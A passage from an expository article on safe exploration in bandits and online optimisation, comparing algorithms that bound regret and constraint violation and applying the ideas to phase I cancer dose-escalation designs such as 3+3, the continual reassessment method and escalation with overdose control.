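If only total violation has to stay small, the learner can skip the mapping and play the recommended action. Sridharan and Yoo prove that regret is then at most L and total violation at most W. Neither bound contains V or κ.

The proof is short. An action in the optimistic set is safe under at least one remaining function, so under the true function it can exceed the limit by no more than its width. Adding up the widths gives W as the bound. Sridharan and Yoo state the result for signed violation, but since a width is never negative, the same argument bounds positive-part violation.

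In the example, this learner starts at action 1, which exceeds the limit of 0.2 by 0.05. With the same idealised estimates as before, it stays there for 16 rounds, until it can rule out values of f up to 0.2. It then moves down towards 0.8 but never reaches it, because the lowest remaining f is always below the true f, which keeps the optimistic limit on the action above the true one.

| After 10,000 rounds | Always plays the pessimistic limit | Always plays the optimistic limit |
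|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rounds | 0 | 10,000 |
| Positive-part violation | 0 | About 38 |
| Regret | About 170 | About −150 |

By the end, the optimistic learner exceeds the limit by only 0.002 per round. That would hardly matter if the limit were a budget, but it would be serious if any violation broke the machine.

The optimistic approach needs less information, but it can need more computation. The optimistic set for an unknown linear constraint can have an awkward shape because it is the union of the safe sets of many possible constraints. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (2025) compares "hard" methods, which enforce the constraint in every round, with "soft" ones, which limit total violation. For linear problems in which the learner sees only the reward and cost of its own action, most hard methods already had computationally easier versions with somewhat weaker regret bounds. No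 efficient soft method was known until the paper proposed two.

### A seed that teaches nothing

In the example so far, keeping every round safe reduces the learner's performance somewhat but does not stop it from learning. With a worse seed, it can learn nothing. Sridharan and Yoo describe a linear problem in which the limit is zero and the seed contains only the zero action. In one dimension, let f and the action a each lie between −1 and 1, with a safe when f × a is at most zero. If f is nonzero, the safe actions are 0 and those with the opposite sign to f. The learner does not know the sign of f, so every action except 0 might be unsafe.

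The pessimistic set therefore contains only 0. Playing 0 returns f × 0 plus noise, which is only noise whatever f is, so the learner can't rule out any constraint functions and faces the same choice in the next round.

Suppose the loss is −a, so higher actions are better, and f is −0.5. The best action, 1, is safe, but a learner that must be certain an action is safe stays at 0 and adds 1 to its regret every round, reaching 10,000 after 10,000 rounds. A learner with a long-run constraint can play 1 immediately without breaking the limit. If f were 0.5, that action would exceed the limit by 0.5, but with the same noise as before, a single measurement would almost always show the sign of f. The learner would then return to 0, having broken the limit once or perhaps a few times.

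This constraint is easy to learn from unrestricted data, since regression predicts it well and its eluder dimension is small, as in the solvable example. But the only permitted action has zero width, so it gives no information, and its extra loss is 1. V reflects this problem by equaling 1 in every round, for any κ.

### Safe sets that cannot grow

A learner can get just as stuck with a larger seed. Suppose there are two actions, A and B. A is the seed and has a loss of 0.5, while B has a loss of 0. The learner knows that g(A) is −0.2, but g(B) could be −0.2 (safe) or 0.2 (unsafe). Playing A gives no information about B, so the learner is equally likely to try B in both cases. An algorithm that is safe with high probability in both cases will therefore almost never try B, and if B is in fact safe, its regret is close to 0.5 per round.

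The lower bound of Sridharan and Yoo generalises this example. They consider a set of actions with three properties:

- Every action in the set is safe.
- Even a learner that knew the exact constraint value of every action in the set could not be sure that any action outside it is safe.
- Every action in the set has a loss at least c higher than the best safe action.

An algorithm that starts with such a set as its seed and must be safe in every round can never choose an action outside it, so its regret is at least c × T.

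They prove that such a set exists whenever the average of V stays above zero in the long run for some κ. Their proof considers a learner that keeps playing the certainly safe action with the largest width. Since the eluder dimension is finite, this learner eventually estimates the constraint to any desired precision on every action it can reach. If the average of V still stays above c, none of those actions comes within c of the best safe one, and together they form the trap. Giving any other algorithm this whole set as its seed can only help it, yet it still gets stuck.

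The theorem assumes that the losses are the same in every round, that there are no contexts, and that every unsafe action has the same loss as the best safe action. It shows only that learning is impossible in the long run unless the average of V falls to zero, not that regret in a run of a given length must be as large as the sum of V.

A small change to the example lets the learner find out whether B is safe. Suppose that g(A) is −0.2 if B is safe and −0.1 if it is not. With noise of 0.1, the average of 16 measurements of A has a standard error of 0.025, which is normally enough to tell the two cases apart. If B is safe, the learner can then switch to it without having tested it. Sridharan and Yoo prove that learning is possible with any finite number of actions as long as a similar link always exists. This means that whenever the pessimistic and optimistic sets differ, some certainly safe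 action must have a width above a fixed minimum. Their algorithm plays the certainly safe action with the largest width until the two sets coincide.

Safe Bayesian optimisation has a similar problem in practice. As *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) explains, these methods converge to the best point they can reach from the seed by safe steps. With a poor seed and cautious settings, they may never leave the region where they started. Measurements from inside that region may not show whether a better safe region or a real hazard lies beyond it.

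### Unrelated options

Sometimes the cost of one action reveals nothing about the cost of another, as may be the case with two different drugs. In a multi-armed bandit, the learner repeatedly chooses among separate options, called arms, and observes a noisy reward and a noisy cost for the one it chose. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that this problem is unsolvable if the constraint must hold with high probability in every round, because the learner can estimate an arm's cost only by playing it, which may already break the limit.

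They solve the problem for linear costs by assuming that the learner can mix the safe action with any other action. Formally, the set of actions must be star-convex around the safe action, meaning it contains every point on the straight line between the safe action and any other action. Suppose the safe action costs 0.2, the limit is 0.3, and another action has an unknown cost of at most 1. A mixture with a share p of the unknown action costs at most 0.2(1 − p) + p, which stays within the limit for p up to 0.125. If the mixture with p = 0.125 costs 0.25 on average, the learner can calculate that the unknown action costs 0.6, twice the limit, without ever playing it on its own.

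This calculation assumes that the cost is linear. Pacchiano and colleagues note that when costs are nonlinear and actions cannot be mixed, some safe actions can be impossible to explore safely.

If the constraint applies only to expected cost, the learner can choose between the arms at random instead of physically mixing them. It plays the unknown arm with probability 0.125 and the safe arm otherwise, so its expected cost is at most 0.875 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 1 = 0.3. The calculation is the same as for a physical mixture, but about one round in eight uses an arm whose mean cost could be 1.

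Pacchiano and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that needs little computation. In each round, it calculates upper estimates of every arm's reward and cost. It then sets the probability of choosing each arm to maximize the estimated reward while keeping the estimated cost within the limit. With one constraint, it never needs to randomize among more than two arms in a round.

The learner keeps mixing arms at random even after it has learned the costs. Suppose the unknown arm has a true cost of 0.6 and the higher reward. As the estimate of its cost falls from 1 towards 0.6, the permitted probability of playing it rises from 0.125 to 0.25. The learner eventually plays this arm in a quarter of all rounds, knowing that it costs twice the limit, because that is the best policy under this constraint. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic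 Regret and Risk*, object to this for clinical trials, where alternating between ineffective placebos and harmful doses does not help patients.

Chen and colleagues propose penalizing each round separately. The penalty is the larger of the reward lost compared with the best safe arm and the amount by which the chosen arm's mean risk exceeds the limit. A high reward therefore cannot make up for an unsafe choice. Their algorithm plays the most promising arm among those that might still be safe, and stops playing an arm when even the lowest plausible estimate of its risk is above the limit.

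They prove that the expected number of unsafe rounds grows only with the logarithm of T. If the risk limit is 0.3 and an arm has a mean risk of 0.6 and a higher reward than the best safe arm, the main term of their bound is about 48 plays of that arm in 10,000 rounds and 72 in a million. Random mixing would play it about 2,500 times in 10,000 rounds and 250,000 times in a million. An arm just over the limit is harder to rule out. With a mean risk of 0.31, the main term for 10,000 rounds is larger than 10,000, so the bound does not limit how often the learner plays that arm in those rounds, although each play exceeds the limit by only 0.01.

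The algorithm begins by playing every arm once, so it needs no safe seed but is unsuitable when a single play of the wrong arm could be catastrophic.

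## Unknown linear limits: what safety at every round costs in performance

When costs are linear, a learner can keep every round safe and still find the best action by mixing untested actions with a known safe one. How much the mixing slows learning depends mainly on the safety gap, which is the difference between the limit and the known safe action's cost.

In a linear problem, an action is a list of d numbers, such as the amounts of d ingredients. Its mean reward and mean cost are two different weighted sums of those numbers, and the learner knows neither set of weights. Pacchiano and colleagues assume that mean rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1. Their learner knows the cost limit τ and one safe action, with reward r0 and cost c0. The safety gap is τ − c0. After each round, the learner observes noisy values of its action's reward and cost.

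### Pessimism about cost, extra optimism about reward

Their algorithm, LC-LUCB, repeats four steps:

1. Estimate both sets of weights by least squares, which means choosing the weights with the smallest total squared error on past measurements.
2. Add a margin for error to each action's estimated cost. The actions that still meet the limit form the pessimistic set.
3. Add a larger margin to each action's estimated reward.
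4. Play the action in the pessimistic set with the highest reward, margin included.

The margins depend on what the learner has tried. An action's margin is small if it relies on an ingredient that many past actions used heavily, and large if it relies on one that few of them used.

A standard way to explore is to add a margin to each action's estimated reward, and without a constraint the ordinary margin is enough. The learner plays the action with the highest optimistic reward, which is the estimate plus the margin. Since the best action is one of the candidates, this optimistic reward is at least as high as the best action's true reward. In each round, the learner therefore loses at most the amount by which it overestimates the reward of the action it plays, and that amount shrinks as data accumulate.

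When the limit is unknown, the pessimistic set may exclude the best safe action. If the limit affects which action is best, that action usually has a cost of exactly τ, so even a tiny margin on its cost pushes it out of the set. The learner could then settle on a mediocre action that it has estimated well, and never collect the data that would bring the best action back. LC-LUCB avoids this by multiplying the reward margin by a factor α.

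### Shrinking towards the safe action

The proof that a large enough α works relies on a mixture of the best action and the safe one. Let C be the ordinary margin on the cost of the best action. The learner's estimate of that cost may be too high by C, and the learner adds another C, so the best action appears to cost at most τ + 2C. A mixture with a share γ of the best action then appears to cost at most

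(1 − γ)c0 + γ(τ + 2C).

This equals τ when γ = (τ − c0)/(τ − c0 + 2C), so the mixture with that share is in the pessimistic set.

The mixture earns less than the best action, by at most (1 − γ)(1 − r0). But the learner overrates the mixture by at least γ(α − 1)C, because its reward is at least as uncertain as its cost. The second amount covers the first if

α = 1 + 2(1 − r0)/(τ − c0).

C cancels out of this formula, so the same factor works in every round, however much the learner knows. The table gives two examples in which the safe action earns 0.5, the best action earns 1, and C is 0.1.

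| | Safety gap 0.2 | Safety gap 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the best action in the mixture | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| True reward of the mixture | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Factor α | 6 | 21 |
| Least amount by which the learner overrates the mixture | 0.25 | 0.4 |

In both columns the optimistic reward of the mixture is at least 1, the true reward of the best action. The learner plays a different action only if that action's optimistic reward is at least as high. So the standard argument applies again, and the learner loses no more than the amount by which it overrates its own action.

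The price is that a larger α makes the learner overrate every action more. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that regret is at most of order

(1 + (1 − r0)/(τ − c0)) × d√T,

up to logarithms. Without a constraint it would be d√T, so the rest is the cost of safety. The problem gets harder as the ratio (1 − r0)/(τ − c0) grows, which happens when the safe action is poor or close to the limit. One sentence in their paper states the reverse, but it contradicts their own bound and seems to be a slip. With several limits, the smallest safety gap determines α.

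With its constants included, the bound is weak even for long runs. Suppose d is 5, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, no action or weight vector is longer than 1, and the guarantee must hold with 95% probability. After a million rounds, the bound is about 135,000 for a gap of 0.2 and about 473,000 for a gap of 0.05. A learner that always played the safe action would lose at most 500,000.

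LC-LUCB probably does much better than this in practice. In ten-dimensional simulations, Pacchiano and colleagues compared it with Safe-LTS, an earlier method that explores by drawing random estimates of the weights. The safe action had zero cost, so the safety gap equalled the limit, which they set to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. LC-LUCB satisfied the constraint and had lower regret than Safe-LTS at all three limits. Learning was harder at lower limits.

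If the learner does not know r0 and c0, it can first estimate them by playing the safe action repeatedly. For a small gap, this adds regret of order (1 − r0)/(τ − c0)², times a logarithm.

### What no algorithm can avoid

Pacchiano and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm, there is a linear problem on which its regret is at least B, where B is the larger of

d√T/(8e²) and (1 − r0)/(21(τ − c0)²).

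The first term is the usual loss from learning which actions earn most, and the second comes from the constraint. With d = 5, r0 = 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the terms are about 8.5 and 0.6 for a gap of 0.2, so the constraint does not raise the bound. For a gap of 0.05, they are about 8.5 and 9.5, so the constraint term is larger.

The theorem requires T to be at least d − 1 and at least 168eB/(1 − r0). The second minimum is about 7,700 rounds for the larger gap and 8,700 for the smaller one, so 10,000 rounds are enough for both. For a gap of 0.04, the formula gives a bound of 14.9, but the theorem applies only if T is at least about 13,600.

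A rough calculation shows why the gap is squared. Suppose the safe action has a cost of 0.2 and an untested action could have a cost of up to 1. If the gap between the safe action's cost and the limit is 0.2, a mixture can safely give the untested action a weight of 1/4. If the gap is 0.05, the weight can be only 1/16. The untested action then contributes a quarter as much to each measurement, so the learner needs 16 times as many measurements to estimate its cost equally well. If the gap is comparable to 1/√T, the learner may need a fixed fraction of the run for these measurements, and regret grows in proportion to T.

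In the upper bound, a small gap multiplies regret throughout the run, while in the lower bound it adds a fixed amount that d√T eventually exceeds. These results therefore do not settle whether a poor safe action hurts performance throughout a long run or only slows the start.

### From exploration phases to √T regret

Early algorithms for this problem set aside a period for exploration. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) proposed one called Safe-LUCB. It first plays random actions from a small region that is safe whatever the unknown weights are, then builds a pessimistic set and chooses optimistically within it, with the ordinary margin. The learner observes only its loss, but the loss and the constraint depend on the same unknown weights, so it can also learn about the limit from its losses.

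The length of the exploration phase depends on how far the best safe action lies below the limit, a distance Amani and colleagues call the safety gap. If the learner knows the gap and it is positive, a phase that grows like log T is long enough to bring the best action into the pessimistic set. The ordinary optimistic argument then applies, and regret is of order √T.

If the best action lies exactly on the limit, no finite amount of data is sure to bring it into the set of actions known to be safe. Exploring for N rounds adds regret of order N and leaves an error of order 1/√N in the estimated limit. Over the rest of a run of T rounds, that error adds regret of about T/√N. The two amounts are equal when N is T^(2/3), so total regret is also of order T^(2/3). For 10,000 rounds, T^(2/3) is about 464, while √T is 100. The same guarantee applies when the learner does not know how far the best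 action is from the limit. In one simulation by Amani and colleagues, Safe-LUCB did far worse without the exploration phase. LC-LUCB does not need this phase because its enlarged reward margin already leads it to choose informative actions, but it does need separate measurements of the constrained quantity.

*Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints* (Chaudhary and Kalathil, 2021) extends the explore-first approach to losses that an adversary changes in every round. An algorithm could hardly know the distance from the best action to the limit in this setting, because the best action depends on future losses. The paper's algorithm, SO-PGD, plays small random variations around a safe action for T^(2/3) rounds and uses the measurements to estimate the constraint. It then fixes a pessimistic safe set and runs projected gradient descent inside it for the remaining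 rounds. Regret is of order T^(2/3), and with high probability no action breaks the limit.

SO-PGD is especially sensitive to a small safety gap because the gap limits the size of the random variations. The theorem's minimum run length grows with the sixth power of 1/gap, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the gap makes the minimum about 64 times as long. In a simulation of a million rounds, including 10,000 of exploration, every action was safe. Regret settled at about 20 × T^(2/3) for linear losses, or 0.2 per round by the end. Chaudhary and Kalathil left open whether any algorithm could reach √T regret without stronger assumptions.

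Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh (2024), in *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints*, showed that one could. Their algorithm, OSOCO, learns the limit while it optimises. Like Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm, it takes a recommended action from the optimistic set and shrinks it into the pessimistic set. It draws on a method that Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023) developed for fixed linear rewards in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*.

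Shrinking the recommended action keeps its direction, so each measurement helps to show whether the recommended action itself is safe. If a recommendation looks good only because its safety is uncertain, playing the shrunken version reduces that uncertainty. Moving to the nearest point of the pessimistic set would also be safe, but it could change the action's direction.

The two sets change as data arrive, which would disrupt an ordinary online learning method. OSOCO therefore keeps them fixed for a phase and updates them only when a measure of the information collected has doubled. There are at most 2d log T phases, or about 92 for d = 5 and 10,000 rounds, so restarting the method at the start of each phase adds little regret.

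Hutchinson and colleagues prove that the loss from shrinking and the regret of the recommendations are both of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Only the bound on the loss from shrinking depends on the safety gap, and it doubles when the gap halves. The original version of OSOCO can require a lot of computation because the optimistic set has an awkward shape. A faster version needs 2d projections per round, but its regret bound is larger by a factor of √d.

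In small simulations averaged over 30 trials, OSOCO had lower regret than SO-PGD and never broke a fixed limit. A primal-dual method that tolerates violations had the lowest regret, but its violations were sizeable.

### Accepting small violations

Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, studied how much a learner gains by accepting violations in the linear problem. Their algorithm, DOSLB, extends their method for separate arms. It plays the most promising action in the optimistic set and needs no known safe action. They count only the positive part of both violation and lost reward.

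They prove that for every algorithm there are problems, even ones where the best action is clearly better than the alternatives, on which either lost reward or violation is at least of order √T. The best action lies at a corner of the safe set, and T noisy measurements can locate that corner only to within about 1/√T. A learner that never breaks the limit has to stay on the safe side of the corner, so it loses reward. DOSLB tends to end up slightly on the unsafe side, so its violation is of order √T, up to logarithms, but its lost reward grows only like log²T.

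The advantage takes time to appear. Ignoring constants, log²T is 85 and √T is 100 after 10,000 rounds, but 191 and 1,000 after a million. DOSLB also avoids the penalty for a small safety gap, because it does not start from a safe action.

If Chen and colleagues ignore violations smaller than a fixed tolerance, the remaining violation also grows only like log²T, so large violations become rare. They argue that many real limits can tolerate small violations. For example, a drop in a liver-function score slightly beyond the limit doctors consider safe has almost the same effect on the patient as a drop just within it. This is a reasonable defence of the later rounds, but it is weaker for the first few, when DOSLB has hardly any data and may treat a very harmful action as possibly safe.

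They add that even actions within a limit on mean cost harm some patients, so raising the mean slightly may not change much. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) starts from a similar observation but adopts a stricter rule, requiring each round's actual cost to stay within the limit with a chosen probability. In its model, the action is a single number, such as a dose, and a higher dose increases both the mean and the variability of the cost. A dose of zero has no cost, so the learner always has a safe action. Regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

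That regret omits much of the reward lost under the stricter rule. Suppose a full dose has a mean cost of 0.5 with a noise level of 0.1, both shrink in proportion to the dose, and the limit is 0.3. A limit on mean cost allows a dose of 0.6. Allowing each round a 1% chance of exceeding the limit reduces the dose to about 0.37 under their formula, and allowing a 5% chance over all 10,000 rounds reduces it to about 0.30. If reward is proportional to dose, this last rule halves the best possible reward. Regret doesn't include this loss because the comparator must follow the same rule.

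### Limits on cumulative reward

In conservative bandits, which Yifan Wu and colleagues introduced in 2016, the learner has a baseline action, such as a company's current strategy. At every round, the learner's cumulative reward must be at least a fraction 1 − a of what the baseline would have earned by then. As in LC-LUCB, the rule applies at every round, but it constrains a running total, so early good rounds can make up for later bad ones.

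Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per round and a is 10%. A learner that starts by playing the baseline nine times can then go one round without reward, since 4.5 is exactly 90% of the 5 that the baseline would have earned in ten rounds. After 1,000 baseline rounds, it can go 111 rounds without reward. This makes exploration much easier. The learner can try an action unrelated to anything it has played before, because a single bad result only uses up part of the margin it has built up above the required 90%.

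The rule suits a company that wants to protect its revenue while it experiments. Chen and colleagues point out that a similar running limit on harm would let the learner expose people to unsafe actions after a long enough safe period. In the example, 111 patients in a row could receive a treatment that does nothing for them.

Chen and colleagues also tested how often methods designed to limit aggregate cost make unsafe choices. They simulated 50,000 rounds with four unrelated options, one of them unsafe, and the best policy always played a single safe option. Their own method played the unsafe option about 550 times. Two methods designed for other constraints, one on total cost and the other on expected cost in each round, played it at least 8,000 times. So even when the best policy never plays an unsafe option, a method designed for an aggregate limit can play one often while it learns.

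### Limits that drift slowly

The methods so far that keep every round safe assume a fixed limit, or at least fixed weights that the learner can estimate from old data. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) shows that a learner can also avoid all violations when the constraint function's value at each action changes by at most a known amount Δ from one round to the next.

The simplest version of its algorithm starts from a known safe action. After each round, the learner sees the whole loss and constraint functions. The constraint value can rise by at most Δ between rounds, so the learner considers only actions that met the previous limit with at least Δ to spare, which are still safe in the new round. Among these, it plays the one that would have had the lowest loss in the previous round. On the overheating machine from the first section, if the limit was 6 in the last round and can move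 by 0.1, the learner plays 5.9.

*Safety in the Face of Adversity* compares the learner with the best safe action in each round rather than with one fixed action, because an action that is safe now may be unsafe later. If the losses are strongly convex and some action always satisfies the constraint by a fixed margin, regret is at most of order √((F + ΔT)T), where F is the total change in the loss functions over the run.

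Because ΔT is multiplied by another T inside the square root, the average bound per round does not fall as the run gets longer if the limit drifts at a fixed rate. With an unchanging loss function and constants ignored, a drift of 0.0001 per round gives a bound of 100 over 10,000 rounds. A drift of 0.01 gives 1,000, an average of 0.1 per round. On the machine, the learner stays 0.1 below the last known limit while the true limit may have risen by 0.1, so it can be 0.2 below the best setting in every round.

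The simple version solves a full constrained optimisation problem in each round. A faster version uses a penalty on violation, like the primal-dual methods that let the learner break the limit. It avoids violations by applying the penalty to the stricter limit, which leaves a margin of Δ, and by adjusting the penalty with two different step sizes.

Both versions need far more information than LC-LUCB or OSOCO, which receive only a noisy measurement of the constraint at the chosen action. A learner with only this feedback must combine many past measurements to estimate the limit, and if the limit drifts, the oldest measurements reflect a constraint that no longer applies.

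## Phase I cancer trials: raising a dose towards an unknown toxic level

In a phase I cancer trial, doctors give people a new drug, often for the first time, and look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. Each round is one patient or a small group, and the action is the dose. The only measurement of the constraint is usually whether a patient has a dose-limiting toxicity, a severe side effect that the investigators specified in advance. These trials often recruit fewer than 100 patients, as Lee, Shen and colleagues (2021) note in *SDF-Bayes*, so data are scarce.

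Investigators decide what share of patients they will accept having a dose-limiting toxicity. This target toxicity rate is often between 20% and 35%, according to *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019). The maximum tolerated dose is the dose whose toxicity rate equals the target. In the earlier sections' terms, g is a dose's toxicity rate minus the target. With a target of 30%, a dose with a rate of 20% has g = −0.1 and is safe.

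A safe dose in this sense still harms some patients. If 30 patients receive a dose that causes severe side effects in exactly 30% of patients on average, about 9 of them will have one. The drugs are too toxic to test on healthy volunteers, so the trials usually enrol patients whose cancer has not responded to standard treatment (Saxena, Rubens and colleagues, 2022, *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials*).

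### From tested doses to untested ones

The starting dose serves as the safe seed, and investigators often derive it from animal studies. For rViscumin, a drug for solid tumours, they started at 10 nanograms per kilogram, which was 1% of the maximum tolerated dose in dogs. A starting dose derived from another species can be wrong. In *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, Li, Zhou and Yan (2024) reviewed trials from 2020 to 2022 and found that in 2.3% of dose-escalation trials, investigators placed the maximum tolerated dose below the lowest dose they had planned.

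Most trials also assume that toxicity rises with the dose. Under this assumption, if a dose is safe, all lower doses are too, and if it is unsafe, so are all higher doses. But the assumption alone does not make it safe to raise the dose, because the toxicity rate could be 5% at one dose and either 6% or 90% at the next.

*Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) adds the assumption that toxicity cannot rise faster than a known slope. Its algorithm looks for the best of several drugs and, with high probability, never gives a dose whose toxicity rate exceeds the limit by more than a small tolerance. Suppose the limit is 30%, the estimated rate at the current dose is 4%, and the margin of error is 12.5 percentage points. The true rate is then at most 16.5%, so the algorithm can raise the dose by an amount that adds at most 13.5 points to the rate.

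The algorithm needs far more patients than a phase I trial has. With a toxicity limit of 30% and yes-or-no outcomes, it must measure toxicity to within about 12.5 percentage points before it can take its first step towards the limit. Its formula requires more than 200 patients at the starting dose for a 95% guarantee over the whole run. Clinical designs raise the dose after a few patients, so their guarantees are weaker.

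### The 3+3 rule

The most common design uses no statistical model:

1. Give the current dose to three patients.
2. If none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity, move to the next dose.
3. If exactly one does, give the same dose to three more patients, and move up only if none of the new three has a toxicity.
4. Otherwise stop, and recommend the dose below.

*Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (Burnett, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2020) describes a stomach cancer trial that used this rule to find a dose of the drug 5-fluorouracil. The trial started at 250 mg per square metre of body surface a day. One patient had a toxicity at 500 mg, but three more patients tolerated that dose, so the trial moved up to 750 mg. Two patients had toxicities at that dose, so the investigators stopped and recommended 500 mg.

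If a dose has toxicity rate p, the chance that three patients all tolerate it is (1 − p)³. The chance that exactly one of three has a toxicity and the next three have none is 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³. The rule therefore moves beyond the dose with probability

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵.

| Toxicity rate of the current dose | Chance of moving to a higher dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
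| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

So about one time in six, the rule moves beyond a dose that harms half of all patients. It is also often too cautious. Suppose the target is 30% and the doses have toxicity rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and so on. Multiplying the chances in the table, as Saxena and colleagues' formula does, shows that the rule recommends the correct dose in only 22% of trials. It recommends a lower dose in 59%, no dose in 9% and a higher dose in 10%. In 32% of trials, at least three patients receive a dose above the target.

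The investigators cannot correct this by changing the target toxicity rate, because the rule does not include one. It leads to the same decisions whether they would accept a rate of 20% or 40%. The decision to raise the dose also does not take into account results from lower doses.

### The continual reassessment method

The continual reassessment method uses the results of every patient so far to estimate the toxicity of every dose. It has four steps:

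1. Before the trial, guess the toxicity rate at each dose.
2. Choose a formula that links the doses, with one or two parameters that the data can change.
3. After each patient or small group, re-estimate the parameters from all the results.
4. Give the next group the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target, and repeat.

One common formula raises each initial guess to the same power a. At the start a is 1, so the estimates equal the guesses. If patients tolerate the drug better than expected, a rises and every estimate falls. In the example below, three patients were treated at each of the first three doses, and one patient at dose 3 had a toxicity. The updated estimates use the value of a that makes these results most likely.

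| Dose | Initial guess | Toxicities | Estimate from all nine patients | Estimate from dose 3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 of 3 | 4% | 13% |
| 2 | 10% | 0 of 3 | 8% | 21% |
| 3 | 20% | 1 of 3 | 17% | 33% |
| 4 | 30% | Not tried | 27% | 44% |
| 5 | 45% | Not tried | 42% | 58% |

With a target of 30%, the method moves up to dose 4, while the 3+3 rule would give dose 3 to three more patients. The method moves up because it also uses the results from the six patients who tolerated the lower doses. From the results at dose 3 alone, it would stay at dose 3. Because the model may still recommend a higher dose after a single toxicity, some investigators do not allow the dose to rise immediately after a patient has had one.

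When there are few results, the model's toxicity estimates depend heavily on its formula and the investigators' initial guesses. Wheeler and colleagues describe a leukaemia trial with five doses from 0.5 to 6 mg per square metre a day and a target toxicity rate of 33%. After three patients had tolerated the lowest dose, the model recommended the highest, although the investigators had initially guessed that its toxicity rate was 50%. They gave 3 mg instead. One of three patients had a toxicity at that dose. The trial then moved to 5 mg, where four of twelve patients had a toxicity. The investigators chose 5 mg as the maximum tolerated dose, with an estimated toxicity rate of 36%. Many trials now forbid skipping an untested dose.

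The method favours the dose with an estimated toxicity rate closest to the target, with no separate limit on the chance of exceeding it. If the target is 35% and two neighbouring doses have rates of 20% and 45%, the method tends to settle on the unsafe 45% dose because it is closer. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020) simulated this case in *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, and 58% of patients received that dose. Investigators can avoid this by requiring the estimated rate to be at or below the target, though the trial may then take longer to reach the right dose.

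The toxicity of the chosen dose can still be very uncertain at the end of a trial. The target toxicity rate in the rViscumin trial, which treated 37 patients, was 20%. The chosen dose had an estimated rate of 16%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 44%, so the true rate could have been more than twice the target.

### Escalation with overdose control

Escalation with overdose control uses a similar model but limits the probability that each patient receives too high a dose:

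1. Start with a probability distribution for the maximum tolerated dose.
2. Update it with the results of all patients so far.
3. Find the highest dose that has at most a chosen probability, often 25%, of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose.
4. Give that dose to the next patient or group, and repeat.

Suppose the distribution is bell-shaped, with a mean of 500 mg and a standard deviation of 100 mg. The method then gives 433 mg, because there is a 25% chance that the maximum tolerated dose is lower than that. If more data reduce the standard deviation to 50 mg without changing the mean, the permitted dose rises to 466 mg. The dose thus approaches the best estimate from below, whereas the continual reassessment method would give 500 mg in both cases.

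Burnett and colleagues describe a lung cancer trial of ceritinib that used a version of this rule. Each patient received the highest dose with less than a 25% chance that its toxicity rate exceeded 33%. Of 19 patients, two had dose-limiting toxicities, one at 600 mg and one at 750 mg. The investigators chose 750 mg, the highest dose they had tried, because under the model it had only a 7.3% chance of exceeding the 33% limit.

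Some designs that use simple models have no such rule. Liao, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials*, criticise one of these, the modified toxicity probability interval design. With a target of 30%, it stays at the same dose even after three of six patients have had toxicities. It divides possible toxicity rates into too low, acceptable and too high, and compares the average probability per percentage point in each range. The acceptable range, from 25% to 35%, is narrow, so it can have the highest average while containing little of the total probability. In this case, the design's model gives an 80% chance that the rate is above 35%. Their hybrid design lowers the dose if that chance reaches 75%, which is still a much weaker rule than a limit of 25%.

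### What a 25% limit per patient allows

If all 30 patients in a trial receive doses with a 25% chance of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose, the expected number of overdoses is 30 × 0.25 = 7.5. An overdose in this sense may or may not cause a severe side effect. The actual number of overdoses may well be lower, because the available doses rarely fall exactly on the 25% limit.

The expected number of overdoses is the same however they are spread across trials. If the 30 patients' risks were independent, only about 1 trial in 5,600 would avoid an overdose altogether. But the risks all depend on the same estimated curve, so overdoses can cluster in the same trials. In the most extreme case, a quarter of trials would overdose all 30 patients and the rest would overdose nobody.

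By Boole's inequality from the first section, the chance of any overdose in a trial of 30 patients is at most 5% if each patient's chance is at most 5%/30, or about 0.17%. With that limit, the permitted dose of the drug with an estimated maximum of 500 mg and a standard deviation of 100 mg would fall from 433 mg to just over 200 mg. In a small trial, the data might never narrow the distribution enough to bring the dose close to 500 mg.

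Assuming that toxicity rises with dose allows a less cautious calculation. If any patient has received an overdose, so has the patient who received the highest dose. The 5% therefore only has to cover moves to a new highest dose. A trial that starts at a safe dose and has five higher ones, with no skipping, makes at most five such moves, so each can have a 1% chance of being too high. In the example, that permits about 267 mg. This is still much lower than the 25% rule allows, and both figures rely on the model being right.

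### Overdoses in published trials

Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues (2012) compared trial designs in *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials*, a review of 84 trials published between 2000 and 2010. Each trial tested a single targeted drug, one that acts on particular molecular pathways, and reached a maximum tolerated dose. The table gives the averages for the three main designs. Accelerated titration raises the dose quickly, often with one patient at each level, and switches to the 3+3 rule when toxicities appear.

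| | 3+3 | Accelerated titration | Modified continual reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 41 | 35 | 6 |
| Patients per trial | 44 | 41 | 38 |
| Patients above the maximum tolerated dose | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| Patients below the maximum tolerated dose | 20 | 19 | 23 |

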